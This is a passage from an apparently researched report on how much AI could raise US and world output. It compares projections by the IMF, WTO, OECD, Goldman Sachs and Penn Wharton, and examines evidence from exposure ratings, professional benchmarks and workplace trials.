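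In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks which unautomated work could hold back growth. He calls work a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless the amount of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. His examples of likely bottlenecks include energy production, food, logistics and science. He calls work accessory if it can stay at the same level while the economy grows, without becoming ever more expensive. He suggests that fine dining, crafts, the performing arts and academic economics may be accessory.

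He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. If only people did a bottleneck task, its value would keep rising as everything else became abundant, until it was worth using AI to do it. AI therefore ends up doing all bottleneck work, while some accessory work may stay with people. From then on, output grows at the same rate as computing power. Wages can't rise above the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

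The argument follows from its assumptions, but one of these is that machines can do physical work. It describes where the economy may end up but gives no date. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reports that, in a model by Davidson and colleagues, growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided automation spreads fast enough.

Robots are also central to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post that disputes Jones and Tonetti's conclusions. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical human worker around 2030, after which energy and other physical limits would replace human labour as the weak links. Growth would then reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The post identifies the source of the disagreement well, but its date for robots is a personal forecast based mainly on AI's progress in cognitive tasks.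 An estimate limited to digital work excludes such robots, so human physical work remains a possible bottleneck.

### What an uplift of 20 to 30 percent requires

Comparing these positions also requires accounting for capital. Barnett treats the 34 percent of tasks that can be done remotely as 34 percent of the economy, but workers receive only about 60 percent of income. Remote tasks therefore account for about 20 percent of GDP, if they pay as much as other tasks. His simplification is correct if capital grows in proportion to output. If the amount of capital stays the same, buildings and machines become a second bottleneck.

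The table shows how much GDP would rise if AI did all remote tasks for free. The estimates use a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function that combines digital work, other work and capital.

| Workers and capital | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves, capital stays the same | +10% | +26% | +43% |
| Everyone moves, capital stays the same | +29% | +51% | +73% |
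| Nobody moves, capital grows with output | +19% | +52% | +92% |
| Everyone moves, capital grows with output | +81% | +130% | +190% |

Only two of the twelve results lie between 20 and 30 percent, and in both, capital has not grown. In one, displaced workers also never find other work. These conditions could hold for a few years after very fast automation. Over decades, people change jobs and investors build what is scarce, so complete automation of remote work would probably raise output by much more than 30 percent, even with σ as low as 0.3.

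A gain of 20 to 30 percent is too low for an economy that has fully adjusted to AI doing all remote work, but it fits one in which remote work takes a third to a half as long as before. If AI doubled output per hour on all remote tasks, GDP would rise by 23 percent at σ = 0.5, provided that workers could move and capital grew with output. If capital stayed the same, GDP would rise by 13 percent. Tripling output per hour would raise GDP by 36 percent if capital grew and 19 percent if it did not. For gains of this size, the exact value of σ hardly matters as long as it is below 1. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3, for example, changes the 23 percent gain to 22 percent.

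## Projections for the world economy

Even if AI raised US output by 20 to 30 percent, world output would rise by a smaller percentage, because most countries have less office work than the United States, pay lower wages and adopt new software more slowly.

### Why poorer economies would gain less

The World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025* scores occupations by how closely the abilities they require match what AI can do. Occupations in the top 30 percent of this index employ about 30 percent of workers in high-income economies, 21 percent in upper middle-income economies, 12 percent in lower middle-income economies and 5 percent in low-income economies. Most of the gap arises because poor countries have few highly skilled jobs. Among highly skilled workers, the share in these occupations is 68 percent in high-income economies and 53 percent in low-income economies.

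The size of the gap between rich and poor countries depends on which occupations are counted as exposed. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, count every occupation above the median. They cite shares of up to 60 percent in advanced economies, 42 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries. By this measure, rich countries are a little over twice as exposed as the poorest, compared with six times by the WTO's measure.

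Automating a task saves less where wages are low. Suppose AI can do an hour of bookkeeping for $2 anywhere in the world. A firm that pays its bookkeepers $40 an hour saves 95 percent, a firm that pays $4 saves half, and a firm that pays $1.50 has no reason to switch. The difference shrinks as AI gets cheaper. At 20 cents an hour, the first firm saves 99.5 percent and the second saves 95 percent.

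AI adoption and access to computing power are uneven too. In a 2025 survey by the WTO and the International Chamber of Commerce, fewer than a third of firms in low-income and lower middle-income economies used AI. Across all countries, 41 percent of small firms and more than 60 percent of large ones did. Some low-income economies have reserved the right to charge tariffs of up to 45 percent on equipment AI needs, and export controls can block access to advanced chips altogether.

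The WTO cites the economists David Autor and Richard Baldwin, who think that AI may help middle-skilled workers and poorer economies most because they are furthest behind the best current practice. For example, a nurse in a district without doctors might use AI to treat patients who would otherwise get no care. That would add output without saving wages, so a calculation based on labour costs would miss it.

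### From rich countries to the world

The effect of these differences on a world total depends on how much each group of countries produces. In Cerutti and colleagues' data, the United States accounts for 25 percent of world GDP, the European Union and Switzerland for 18 percent, and other advanced economies for 17 percent. Together that is about 61 percent. If these economies gained 30 percent and the rest gained 10 percent, the world would gain:

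0.61 × 30 + 0.39 × 10 = 22 percent

If only the United States gained 30 percent and all other countries gained 10 percent, world output would rise by 15 percent. The result also depends on how countries are weighted. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries reduces the rich economies' share of world output to roughly 40 percent, which lowers the world gain in the first example to 18 percent.

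A large gain in all the rich economies would therefore raise world output by close to 20 percent even if poorer countries benefited little. If output rose by 30 percent in the rich economies, the other countries would need a gain of less than 5 percent for the world to reach 20 percent. The official projections are much lower mainly because they start from a small gain in the rich economies.

### Scaling the gain by country

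Cerutti and colleagues begin with simulations for the United Kingdom, in which AI raises TFP by 1.3 or 3.4 percent over ten years. They then adjust this gain for each region:

TFP gain = benchmark gain × (exposure × preparedness, relative to the benchmark country) × access

Exposure is the share of workers in highly exposed occupations. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access equals 1 if a region can get the chips, data and software it wants. For the United States, the adjustment produces TFP gains of 1.5 and 4.3 percent.

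In construction and most services, low-income countries score 0.47 for exposure and 0.35 for preparedness, compared with 0.67 and 0.77 for the United States. Multiplying the two scores gives low-income countries about a third of the US productivity gain, whereas exposure alone would give them about 70 percent. The formula leaves out wages, so it probably understates the gap.

Cerutti and colleagues enter the gains into the IMF's model of the world economy, which adds the effects of investment, trade, and monetary and fiscal policy. The table shows GDP after ten years, relative to a projection without AI.

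| Region | Share of world GDP | Preparedness | GDP gain, low case | GDP gain, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.1% | 0.77 | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 17.4% | 0.73 | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 18.2% | 0.68 | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 16.8% | 0.64 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging: Latin America, Middle East, Africa | 7.1% | 0.50 | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging: Asia, Central Asia, Russia | 8.5% | 0.50 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
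| Low-income countries | 1.5% | 0.35 | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Rest of the world | 5.5% | 0.35 | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| World | 100% | | 1.3% | nearly 4% |

The paper's introduction gives the US gains as 1.9 and 5.6 percent. In the high case, the world gains about three quarters as much as the United States. If the same proportion held for larger gains, a US gain of 20 percent would mean a gain of about 15 percent for the world.

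China ranks in the middle because it is well prepared but has a large manufacturing sector, where few jobs count as exposed. Cerutti and colleagues point out that this may understate China's gain, since AI could improve factory robots as well as office work.

In another scenario, low-income countries and emerging markets other than China have limited access to AI technology, which halves their productivity gains. Their GDP gain falls by about one percentage point on average, and the US gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries. The affected countries produce only about a fifth of world output, so this directly lowers the world gain by around 0.2 points. Better preparation in poorer countries only partly closes the gap.

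*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Bank for International Settlements, 2025), a study of 56 economies and 16 industries, estimates that emerging economies gain less from AI than advanced ones in the short run. This is partly because more of their output comes from industries with low exposure to AI, and partly because they are less ready to adopt new technology. The study measures each industry's exposure with US data, which implies that a bank in Lagos divides its work among tasks much as a bank in Chicago does. If the Lagos bank employs more people to handle cash and fewer to analyse data, its exposure is lower than the US data suggest.

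The IMF also estimated that AI could boost world GDP by 0.5 percentage points a year, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI economic gains likely to outweigh emissions cost, says IMF* (2025). Over five years that adds up to about 2.5 percent, almost the same as the 2.4 percent that Cerutti and colleagues project by then in their high case. Both figures come from the IMF and appeared in the same month, so they probably share assumptions.

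### What trade adds

The WTO projects a GDP gain about three times the IMF's high case. WTO economists simulated the world economy to 2040 and found that AI would raise world GDP by 12.0 to 13.2 percent and world trade by 34 to 37 percent. These are differences from a world without AI advances, as Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues (2025) explain for trade in *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*. Part of the gap comes from the WTO's longer horizon, but at a steady pace its GDP figures would still amount to about 8 percent after ten years, twice the IMF's high case.

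The WTO's model contains an AI services industry that sells to other industries at home and abroad. Firms move tasks from workers to these services, which raises productivity. AI also makes trade cheaper, for example by translating documents and speeding up customs clearance. AI takes over about 3 percent of low-skilled workers' tasks and 7 to 9 percent of other workers' tasks. Freeing that much labour would by itself raise output by less than 10 percent, even if the AI cost nothing, so cheaper trade and additional capital presumably account for a good part of the projected increase in output.

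Four scenarios differ in how far poorer economies catch up.

| GDP gain by 2040 | World | High-income | Middle-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catch-up | 12.0% | 13.7% | 10.6% | 7.6% |
| Better digital infrastructure and policy | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.4% | 11.0% |
| Also better at using AI | 13.2% | 12.4% | about 14% | 15.3% |
| Better at producing AI services | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.5% | 11.0% |

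Poorer countries clearly gain more than rich ones only in the third scenario, which assumes that they match the leading country's productivity in every task that AI automates. Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues (2025) call this the most favourable case in *Through the looking glass*, the technical paper behind the simulations. The low-income economies' gain doubles, but they produce only a few percent of world output, so the scenario adds little more than one percentage point to the world total. Learning to produce AI services makes hardly any difference, since countries can import them.

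The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has extended its estimates from the United States to other countries. Its paper *Miracle or Myth?* estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US total factor productivity growth, and somewhat less elsewhere because of slower adoption. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) then projected that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the most exposed countries, such as the United States and the United Kingdom. The top of that range compounds to about 14 percent over a decade. The projected gains in several other G7 countries are up to 50 percent smaller, because finance and information technology make up less of their economies and they are assumed to adopt AI more slowly.

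The latest update, *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), covers all OECD and G20 economies. Its central scenario assumes that AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did. Under that assumption, the paper projects that AI will add 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of real income per person over the next decade, depending on the country, for a total gain of 1 to 10 percent.

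Real income differs from GDP because it also reflects what a country can buy abroad. If AI makes American software and financial services cheaper, a country that imports them becomes better off even if its own output stays the same. A country that exports such services and adopts AI late has to sell them at lower prices even though its own costs have not fallen. Filippucci and colleagues find that countries can benefit from AI adoption elsewhere but need to adopt it themselves to stay competitive. Countries may also learn how to use AI from trading partners who adopted it earlier.

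### How long the gains take to arrive

Goldman Sachs's 2023 estimate of a 7 percent gain in world GDP over ten years is still the best-known figure for the world. Its economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated that AI could automate about 25 percent of work tasks in advanced economies and 10 to 20 percent in emerging ones. They calculated that, with widespread adoption, annual productivity growth would rise for a decade by about 1.5 percentage points in the United States, by a similar amount in other major developed economies, and by 0.7 to 1.3 points in most emerging economies.

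Goldman Sachs estimates that these gains, taken at face value, could raise world GDP by as much as 15 percent in the long run. Using the IMF's GDP shares gives nearly the same result, 13 to 15 percent. But the calculation assumes that displaced workers find new jobs and that investors supply enough capital. Briggs and Kodnani expect a smaller net effect for two further reasons. Their ordinary growth forecasts already include continued technological progress, so adding all of AI's contribution would count some of it twice. Productivity growth has also been slowing, so part of AI's contribution may only offset that slowdown.

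Their forecast by calendar year is much lower. They expect a measurable effect on US GDP from 2027 and on other economies in the following years. By 2034, they expect AI to add 0.4 percentage points to annual growth in the United States, 0.3 in other developed markets and 0.2 in advanced emerging markets. Weighted by GDP, this is less than 0.3 points for the world. If the boost built up steadily from 2027, world GDP would be only about 1 percent higher by 2034 than in the bank's forecast without it. They expect a delay because electric motors and personal computers raised national productivity only once about half of the affected businesses had adopted them.

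The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania that analyses US fiscal policy, gives the most detailed account of such a delay. Its projection covers only the United States, but is a useful low case because the group states every input.

Penn Wharton estimates that 40 percent of labour income is exposed to AI and assumes the same share for GDP. This is twice Acemoglu's figure, although both use the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The raters sorted tasks by how much of the work AI could do, and gave the middle category, 50 to 90 percent, a score of 0.5. Acemoglu took this score to mean exactly half the work and left these tasks out, whereas Penn Wharton counted them at 70 percent. The second reading fits the raters' definitions better. Penn Wharton estimates that AI could do 76 percent of office and administrative work, 50 percent of management, 23 percent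 of the work of doctors and other healthcare practitioners, and 9 percent of construction work.

Penn Wharton then applies Acemoglu's diffusion share of 23 percent, so AI affects just under 10 percent of GDP. That share rises to around 15 percent over two decades as AI becomes profitable for more tasks and the exposed industries outgrow the others. The average saving in labour costs rises from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades. With a labour share of 57 percent, the long-run TFP gain is 1.3 percent using the starting values and 3.4 percent using the later ones.

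An adoption curve spreads this gain over time. Ten years after the launch of earlier workplace technologies such as the personal computer and the internet, 40 to 50 percent of workers were using them, and adoption then slowed sharply. If AI follows a similar path, it adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027, 0.18 in 2030 and about 0.2 at the peak in 2032. The contribution falls to 0.1 points by the end of the 2030s, because firms are already using AI for most of the work where it is profitable.

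Shifts between industries, by contrast, keep national growth slightly higher, because the industries most exposed to AI also have faster productivity growth for other reasons and become a larger part of the economy. The cumulative gain is 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. Including tasks of which AI could do less than half raises the exposed share to 48 percent and the 2075 gain to 4.4 percent.

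Two of the projection's assumptions make these figures low. The first is that GDP rises by no more than TFP, which leaves out any extra investment. If capital grew in line with output, the GDP gain would be about 2.6 percent in 2035 and 6.5 percent in 2075. The second, more serious assumption is that the list of exposed tasks stays the same for fifty years. AI becomes better and cheaper at the tasks that raters considered feasible at the time of GPT-4, but it never becomes able to do others. That may be a reasonable simplification for 2030, but it is very hard to defend for 2075.

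Wider adoption alone would not bring the projection near 20 percent. If firms eventually used AI for all of the 40 percent of work that is exposed to it, instead of 15 percent, scaling the gain in proportion would raise it from 3.7 to about 10 percent in 2075.

### What a 20 percent gain for the world would require

None of these institutions projects a 20 percent gain in world output, and neither did the consultancies PwC and McKinsey in their older forecasts for 2030. The table converts the main projections into extra growth per year because they cover different periods.

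| Projection | Economies | Horizon | Gain | Extra points of growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerutti and colleagues, low case | World | 10 years | 1.3% | 0.1 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | United States | 2035 | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| Cerutti and colleagues, high case | World | 10 years | nearly 4% | 0.4 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | World | 10 years | 7% | 0.7 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | OECD and G20 countries | 10 years | 1–10% (real income per person) | 0.1–0.95 |
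| WTO | World | 2040 | 12.0–13.2% | 0.8 |
| 20 percent in ten years | World | 10 years | 20% | 1.8 |
| 20 percent by 2040 | World | 15 years | 20% | 1.2 |

The WTO's projection comes closest to a 20 percent gain in world output, at about two thirds of the pace needed to reach it by 2040. In the IMF's model, if results grow in proportion to the inputs, a gain of that size would require US total factor productivity to rise by about 22 percent over ten years. That is five times the IMF's high case and well above the 12.4 percent that Aghion and Bunel get with their most favourable inputs.

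*The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, a BIS paper, uses a model fitted to US data on trade between industries, although its simulated output gain of almost 30 percent is sometimes listed among the global estimates. The result also depends heavily on which industries become more productive. For the same rise in aggregate productivity, output grows twice as much when AI improves industries that make consumer goods and services as when it improves those that make investment goods. A country with a different mix of industries could therefore get a quite different result from the same AI.

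Global models project gains above 20 percent when they assume a much more powerful technology. *GATE*, for example, assumes that AI can eventually do physical as well as digital work. Ye and colleagues added AI to DICE, a standard model of the world economy and climate, and compared two scenarios. If AI resembles earlier information technology, output per person grows by about 2.1 percent a year in the second half of the century. Without AI, growth gradually falls to 1.8 percent by 2100. If the gap between the two opened steadily from 2050, the world would be about 8 percent richer by 2100 than without AI. If AI resembles the Industrial Revolution, growth reaches 4.1 percent in 2100. At that rate, AI adds another 20 percent to output roughly every eight years.

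Ye and colleagues chose these two cases as lower and upper bounds from a literature with widely differing views, so the model cannot show which is more likely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) has a similar limitation, because it derives its paths for world GDP per person from other studies' descriptions of AI's future.

The model by Ye and colleagues includes climate damage, which the other projections leave out. Higher output and more data centres increase greenhouse gas emissions. If climate policy stays weak, the resulting damage offsets about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the first case and a quarter in the second. With an optimal carbon tax, the loss falls to about 4 percent of the gains in the first case and 1 percent in the second.

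## Evidence on how much work AI can do

Every projection described so far needs an estimate of the share of work exposed to AI, and published values run from about 14 to 60 percent. Most of that range comes from differences in how studies define exposure. A single set of ratings from 2023 gives values from 14 to 56 percent, depending on how one counts tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software.

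### Ratings of task descriptions

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) provides the ratings that both Acemoglu and the Penn Wharton Budget Model used. Human raters and an early version of GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. A task is directly exposed if a chatbot alone could save that much time. Tasks that would first require building software around the model, or adding the ability to handle images, form a separate class. Tasks with smaller time savings, such as 30 percent, count as unexposed.

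| Weight given to tasks that need added software | Human raters | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 14% |
| Half | 31% | 35% |
| Full | 47% | 56% |

The middle row is the one that later studies usually quote, but the half weight is a convention with no measurement behind it.

The close match in the top row overstates how much the human raters and GPT-4 agreed on individual tasks. They agreed on direct exposure for 81 percent of tasks, but both rated most tasks as unexposed, so about 75 percent agreement would be expected by chance. With full weight, they agreed on 82 percent, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. So in 2023 they largely agreed about what AI might eventually do, but hardly at all about which tasks it could already do. The human raters knew language models well, but mostly did not work in the occupations they were rating.

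These ratings are more than three years old, but policy studies still rely on them, as Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Exposure Scores*. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico gave the 2023 instructions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model. Newer models have therefore not produced a better estimate. For example, Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them much lower, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*.

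Models agree much more on which tasks require a body. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had three models sort nearly 18,000 tasks this way, and any two models agreed on 94 to 95 percent of them. About 44 percent of the tasks were physical, so AI without robots could do at most roughly 56 percent of the work if all tasks count equally. Weighting tasks by wages would probably raise that limit, because physical jobs tend to pay less.

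The most careful update is *Who Counts as Exposed?* by Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026). They asked seven open-weight models to rate every task again, now for an AI agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software. Each model received recent news and research about the task, split the task into steps, and based its rating on the step that takes up most of the time. The share of tasks classed as needing added software or vision fell from 41 percent to between 12 and 24 percent, depending on the model. The share rated as directly exposed rose in six of the seven models. The averages imply that about 19 to 25 percent of tasks are directly exposed, and 37 to 43 percent if tasks that need added software or vision count in full.

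Some occupations' scores changed a lot in the version of the index that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to match Claude usage. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05. The overall level of the scores still depends on the prompt. Without the background material and step-by-step instructions, the same seven models gave an average score of 0.465 instead of 0.311.

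### Jobs that people can do from home

During the pandemic, Dingel and Neiman used surveys of workers in each occupation to rule out jobs that require, for example, working outdoors, operating vehicles or handling objects. The remaining jobs accounted for 46 percent of wages. This classification involves no judgement about AI.

Unlike the ratings, this figure does not go out of date as AI improves, but it is only a loose guide to what AI can do. A nurse's job fails the test although it includes hours of record-keeping, and a psychotherapist's may pass although many patients want a human being. Barnett counts remote tasks rather than whole jobs, which solves the first problem but not the second.

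### Whether automation pays

The 23 percent diffusion share in Acemoglu's formula comes from *Beyond AI Exposure*, by Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024). They identified 420 visual tasks, such as checking products for defects, and estimated how accurate a computer vision system would have to be to replace the worker. They compared the cost of building that system with the wages it would save. Visual tasks account for 1.6 percent of pay in US businesses outside farming. The tasks that would be worth the cost of automating account for 0.4 percent, which is 23 percent of the pay for visual tasks.

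One example is a bakery whose five bakers spend 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save $14,000 a year, or about $64,000 in present value over the system's assumed five-year life. Engineering alone would cost about $2.9 million over the same period, so on these figures the bakery would need more than 200 bakers to break even. The engineering costs come from a single case study of a forecasting system, whereas the bakery would need a vision system. With free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share worth automating rises to 49 percent.

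The calculation assumes that each firm builds its own system, but firms usually buy access to a language model that one developer has trained and sells to millions of users. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a follow-up from the same MIT group, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) find that when each firm builds its own system, only about 11 percent of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating, even if firms can automate just part of a task. The share rises sharply when all firms with the same task use one system. Neither 11 nor 23 percent is therefore a sound estimate for language models. Svanberg and colleagues also left out AI that helps workers without replacing them, which is much of what people use chatbots for.

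### What people already use AI for

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic measure "observed exposure" from records of Claude use. A task counts if it appears at least 100 times in work-related use and Eloundou and colleagues rated it as feasible. A task gets full weight where Claude does it alone and half weight where Claude assists. Each occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

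The result can be too low because it misses work done with other companies' products. Massenkoff and McCrory cite authorizing drug refills, a task rated fully exposed in 2023 that never appeared in their data. The result can also overstate how much work AI is doing, because a task counts as covered even if only a small minority of the people who do it use Claude. Tasks rated infeasible in 2023 can never count, so the measure cannot show what those ratings missed.

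Data on Claude use support the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues in one respect, since 97 percent of that use falls on tasks they considered feasible. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, have no observed exposure to AI.

Computer programmers show how far the methods can differ for one occupation.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| 2023 ratings, half weight for added software | 74%, average for computer and mathematical jobs |
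| 2023 ratings, as Anthropic reports them | 94%, same group |
| Work from home | The whole job counts |
| Cost test | Not covered, because programming is not a vision task |
| Observed exposure | 75% for programmers, 33% for the group |

The 74 percent figure comes from *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank and Javadian Sabet, 2026). Anthropic's 94 percent figure presumably fully counts tasks that need added software. The 23 percent diffusion share thus includes no evidence about the occupation where AI use is most common.

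### Tests against professionals

All these methods infer what AI can do from job descriptions or records of use. Since 2025, researchers have also given AI models the kind of work people are paid to do and compared the results with what professionals delivered.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested AI models on work from 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal document or a sales forecast. The published results cover 220 of these tasks, which take an expert nearly seven hours each on average. Other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

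GPT-4o's work was at least as good as the professional's in about 12 percent of comparisons. The figure was 39 percent for GPT-5 and 47.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study. By December 2025, it had reached 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 and 74.1 percent for GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Towards AI's *GPT-5.2 Arrives with a Breakthrough on GDPVal and long context*. Models released since then are probably better.

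Somebody still has to check the work. In GDPval, a professional needs 404 minutes to do an average task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If the professional discards every attempt that is worse than their own work and starts again, the expected time is:

model time + 109 + (1 − success rate) × 404 minutes

With GPT-5, which takes four or five minutes, the formula gives about 360 minutes, a saving of 11 percent. At GPT-5.2's success rate, the same formula gives about 231 minutes, a saving of 43 percent. Eloundou and colleagues require the time to be halved for a task to count as exposed, which would take a success rate of about 78 percent. Even a model that never failed would save only 72 percent of the time unless the review became quicker.

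The formula is probably too strict, because people can repair a flawed draft and get faster at reviewing. When experts looked again at a sample of GPT-5's failures, they judged only about 29 percent of them unfit for use. But the formula ignores the harm from serious mistakes that a reviewer misses. About 3 percent of the failures, such as a wrong diagnosis, would have been catastrophic in real life.

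GDPval's biggest limitation is that its instructions fully explain each task and come with the necessary files, so the model doesn't have to work out what needs doing. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions to 42 percent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. GDPval also excludes work that depends on confidential data, specialized company software, conversations with other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge.

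### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on larger pieces of work, using 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay in fields such as product design, architecture, video, game development and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Two other 2026 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 percent.

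Scores on the index are lower than on GDPval partly because a project fails if one essential part is missing or a file does not open. Many of the projects also involve images, sound or 3D models, which are rare in ordinary office work. A score of 41 percent therefore does not mean that AI can do 41 percent of remote work, and AI can probably do a higher share of the work on reports and spreadsheets.

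The rise from 2.5 percent nevertheless makes many earlier judgements about AI agents obsolete. It is also consistent with the finding that fewer tasks now need added software, since agents can operate much existing software themselves. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task.

A small improvement in every step of a project can turn many near misses into acceptable work, so AI's success rate on whole projects can jump without an equally sudden jump in ability. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had workers evaluate how AI handled over 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations, and collected more than 17,000 evaluations. They found little evidence of abrupt surges confined to small groups of tasks. If progress is that broad, the share of work exposed to AI should keep growing across many occupations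 instead of stopping at programming.

Both benchmarks leave out much of ordinary work. Freelance projects involve one client and little coordination with colleagues, and the agents in the test cannot ask the client to clarify a vague brief. Neither benchmark tests responsibility. A model may draft flawless accounts, but an auditor still has to sign them and answer for errors. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that their raters had trouble rating such tasks, where rules or customs call for human judgement.

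### Which exposed shares the results support

Combining the tests with Dingel and Neiman's figure gives a rough check. If AI could do 41 percent of the work in jobs that people can do from home, as it did on the Remote Labor Index, that would be 19 percent of all work, measured by wages. At GPT-5.2 Pro's success rate on GDPval, it would be 34 percent. The first figure is probably too low for office work. The second is probably too high, because GDPval's tasks come so well prepared. Both ignore the digital parts of jobs that people cannot do from home. They also count only work that AI does about as well as a professional, although AI can speed up tasks that it cannot complete alone.

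Acemoglu's 20 percent, which Merali also used, is close to the lower figure and to the direct exposure that Mouchel and colleagues' ratings imply. It is a defensible, cautious estimate for AI in 2026, but it is too low for the mid-2030s because it leaves almost no room for progress. Penn Wharton's 40 percent has better support because it matches the new ratings when tasks that need added software count in full.

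Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent, and the 50 percent in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, are close to the share of all tasks that are non-physical. AI would have to speed up nearly all of these tasks, including negotiation, teaching and care, to reach either figure. No test has yet shown that it can, but the pace of AI progress over the past year makes 50 percent by the early 2030s a reasonable assumption for a high scenario.

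The 2023 figure of 14 percent for direct exposure is out of date because it assumes a chatbot that could not browse the web or open a spreadsheet. The 2023 scores for individual occupations are even less reliable. Some are too high and others too low, as the scores for paralegals and court reporters show.

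## Evidence from controlled trials of AI at work

Even if a large share of work is exposed to AI, output rises little if AI saves only a few minutes per task. The best evidence on how much AI helps with each task comes from trials in which researchers give AI to some workers and not to others, then compare their speed or output. People who choose to use AI may have been faster to begin with, so comparing them with non-users doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Assigning AI at random does, if the trial is large enough.

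According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), AI usually raises productivity on individual tasks by 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies and by 15 to 30 percent in most experiments in real workplaces, with outliers in both directions. The large forecasts depend on larger gains, of 57 percent in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario for 2030, 123 percent in their extreme one, and 175 percent in Merali's calculation.

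### Trials of AI assistants

The best-known workplace result comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer support agents whose employer gave them an assistant based on GPT-3. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Novices resolved about a third more, while the most skilled agents worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality. The company introduced the tool in stages without randomizing who got it first, so this is strictly a natural experiment, comparing agents who had the tool with those still waiting for it.

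In the writing trial that Acemoglu used, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang set 453 professionals short tasks, such as reports and delicate emails, and gave a randomly chosen half of them ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT needed about 40 percent less time. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review that Bengio and colleagues rely on, also describes a trial in which law students using GPT-4 needed 22 percent less time to draft contracts, complaints and client memos.

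*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) cites both laboratory and workplace evidence on software development. In the laboratory, programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a small JavaScript task 55.8 percent faster than those without it. Cui and colleagues combined workplace experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, and found that those with an AI assistant completed 26 percent more tasks.

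These trials tested models that are several generations old. *AI and the future of work* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a trial of a leading model from early 2025. AISI gave 500 people recruited online four tasks that resemble common parts of many jobs. AI raised the quality of their answers by 25 percent and the points they scored per minute by 61 percent. Together these figures imply about 22 percent less time per task, but the measured difference in time was not statistically significant.

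### Experienced developers who were slower with AI

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to make them 20 to 24 percent faster, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent (METR 2026).

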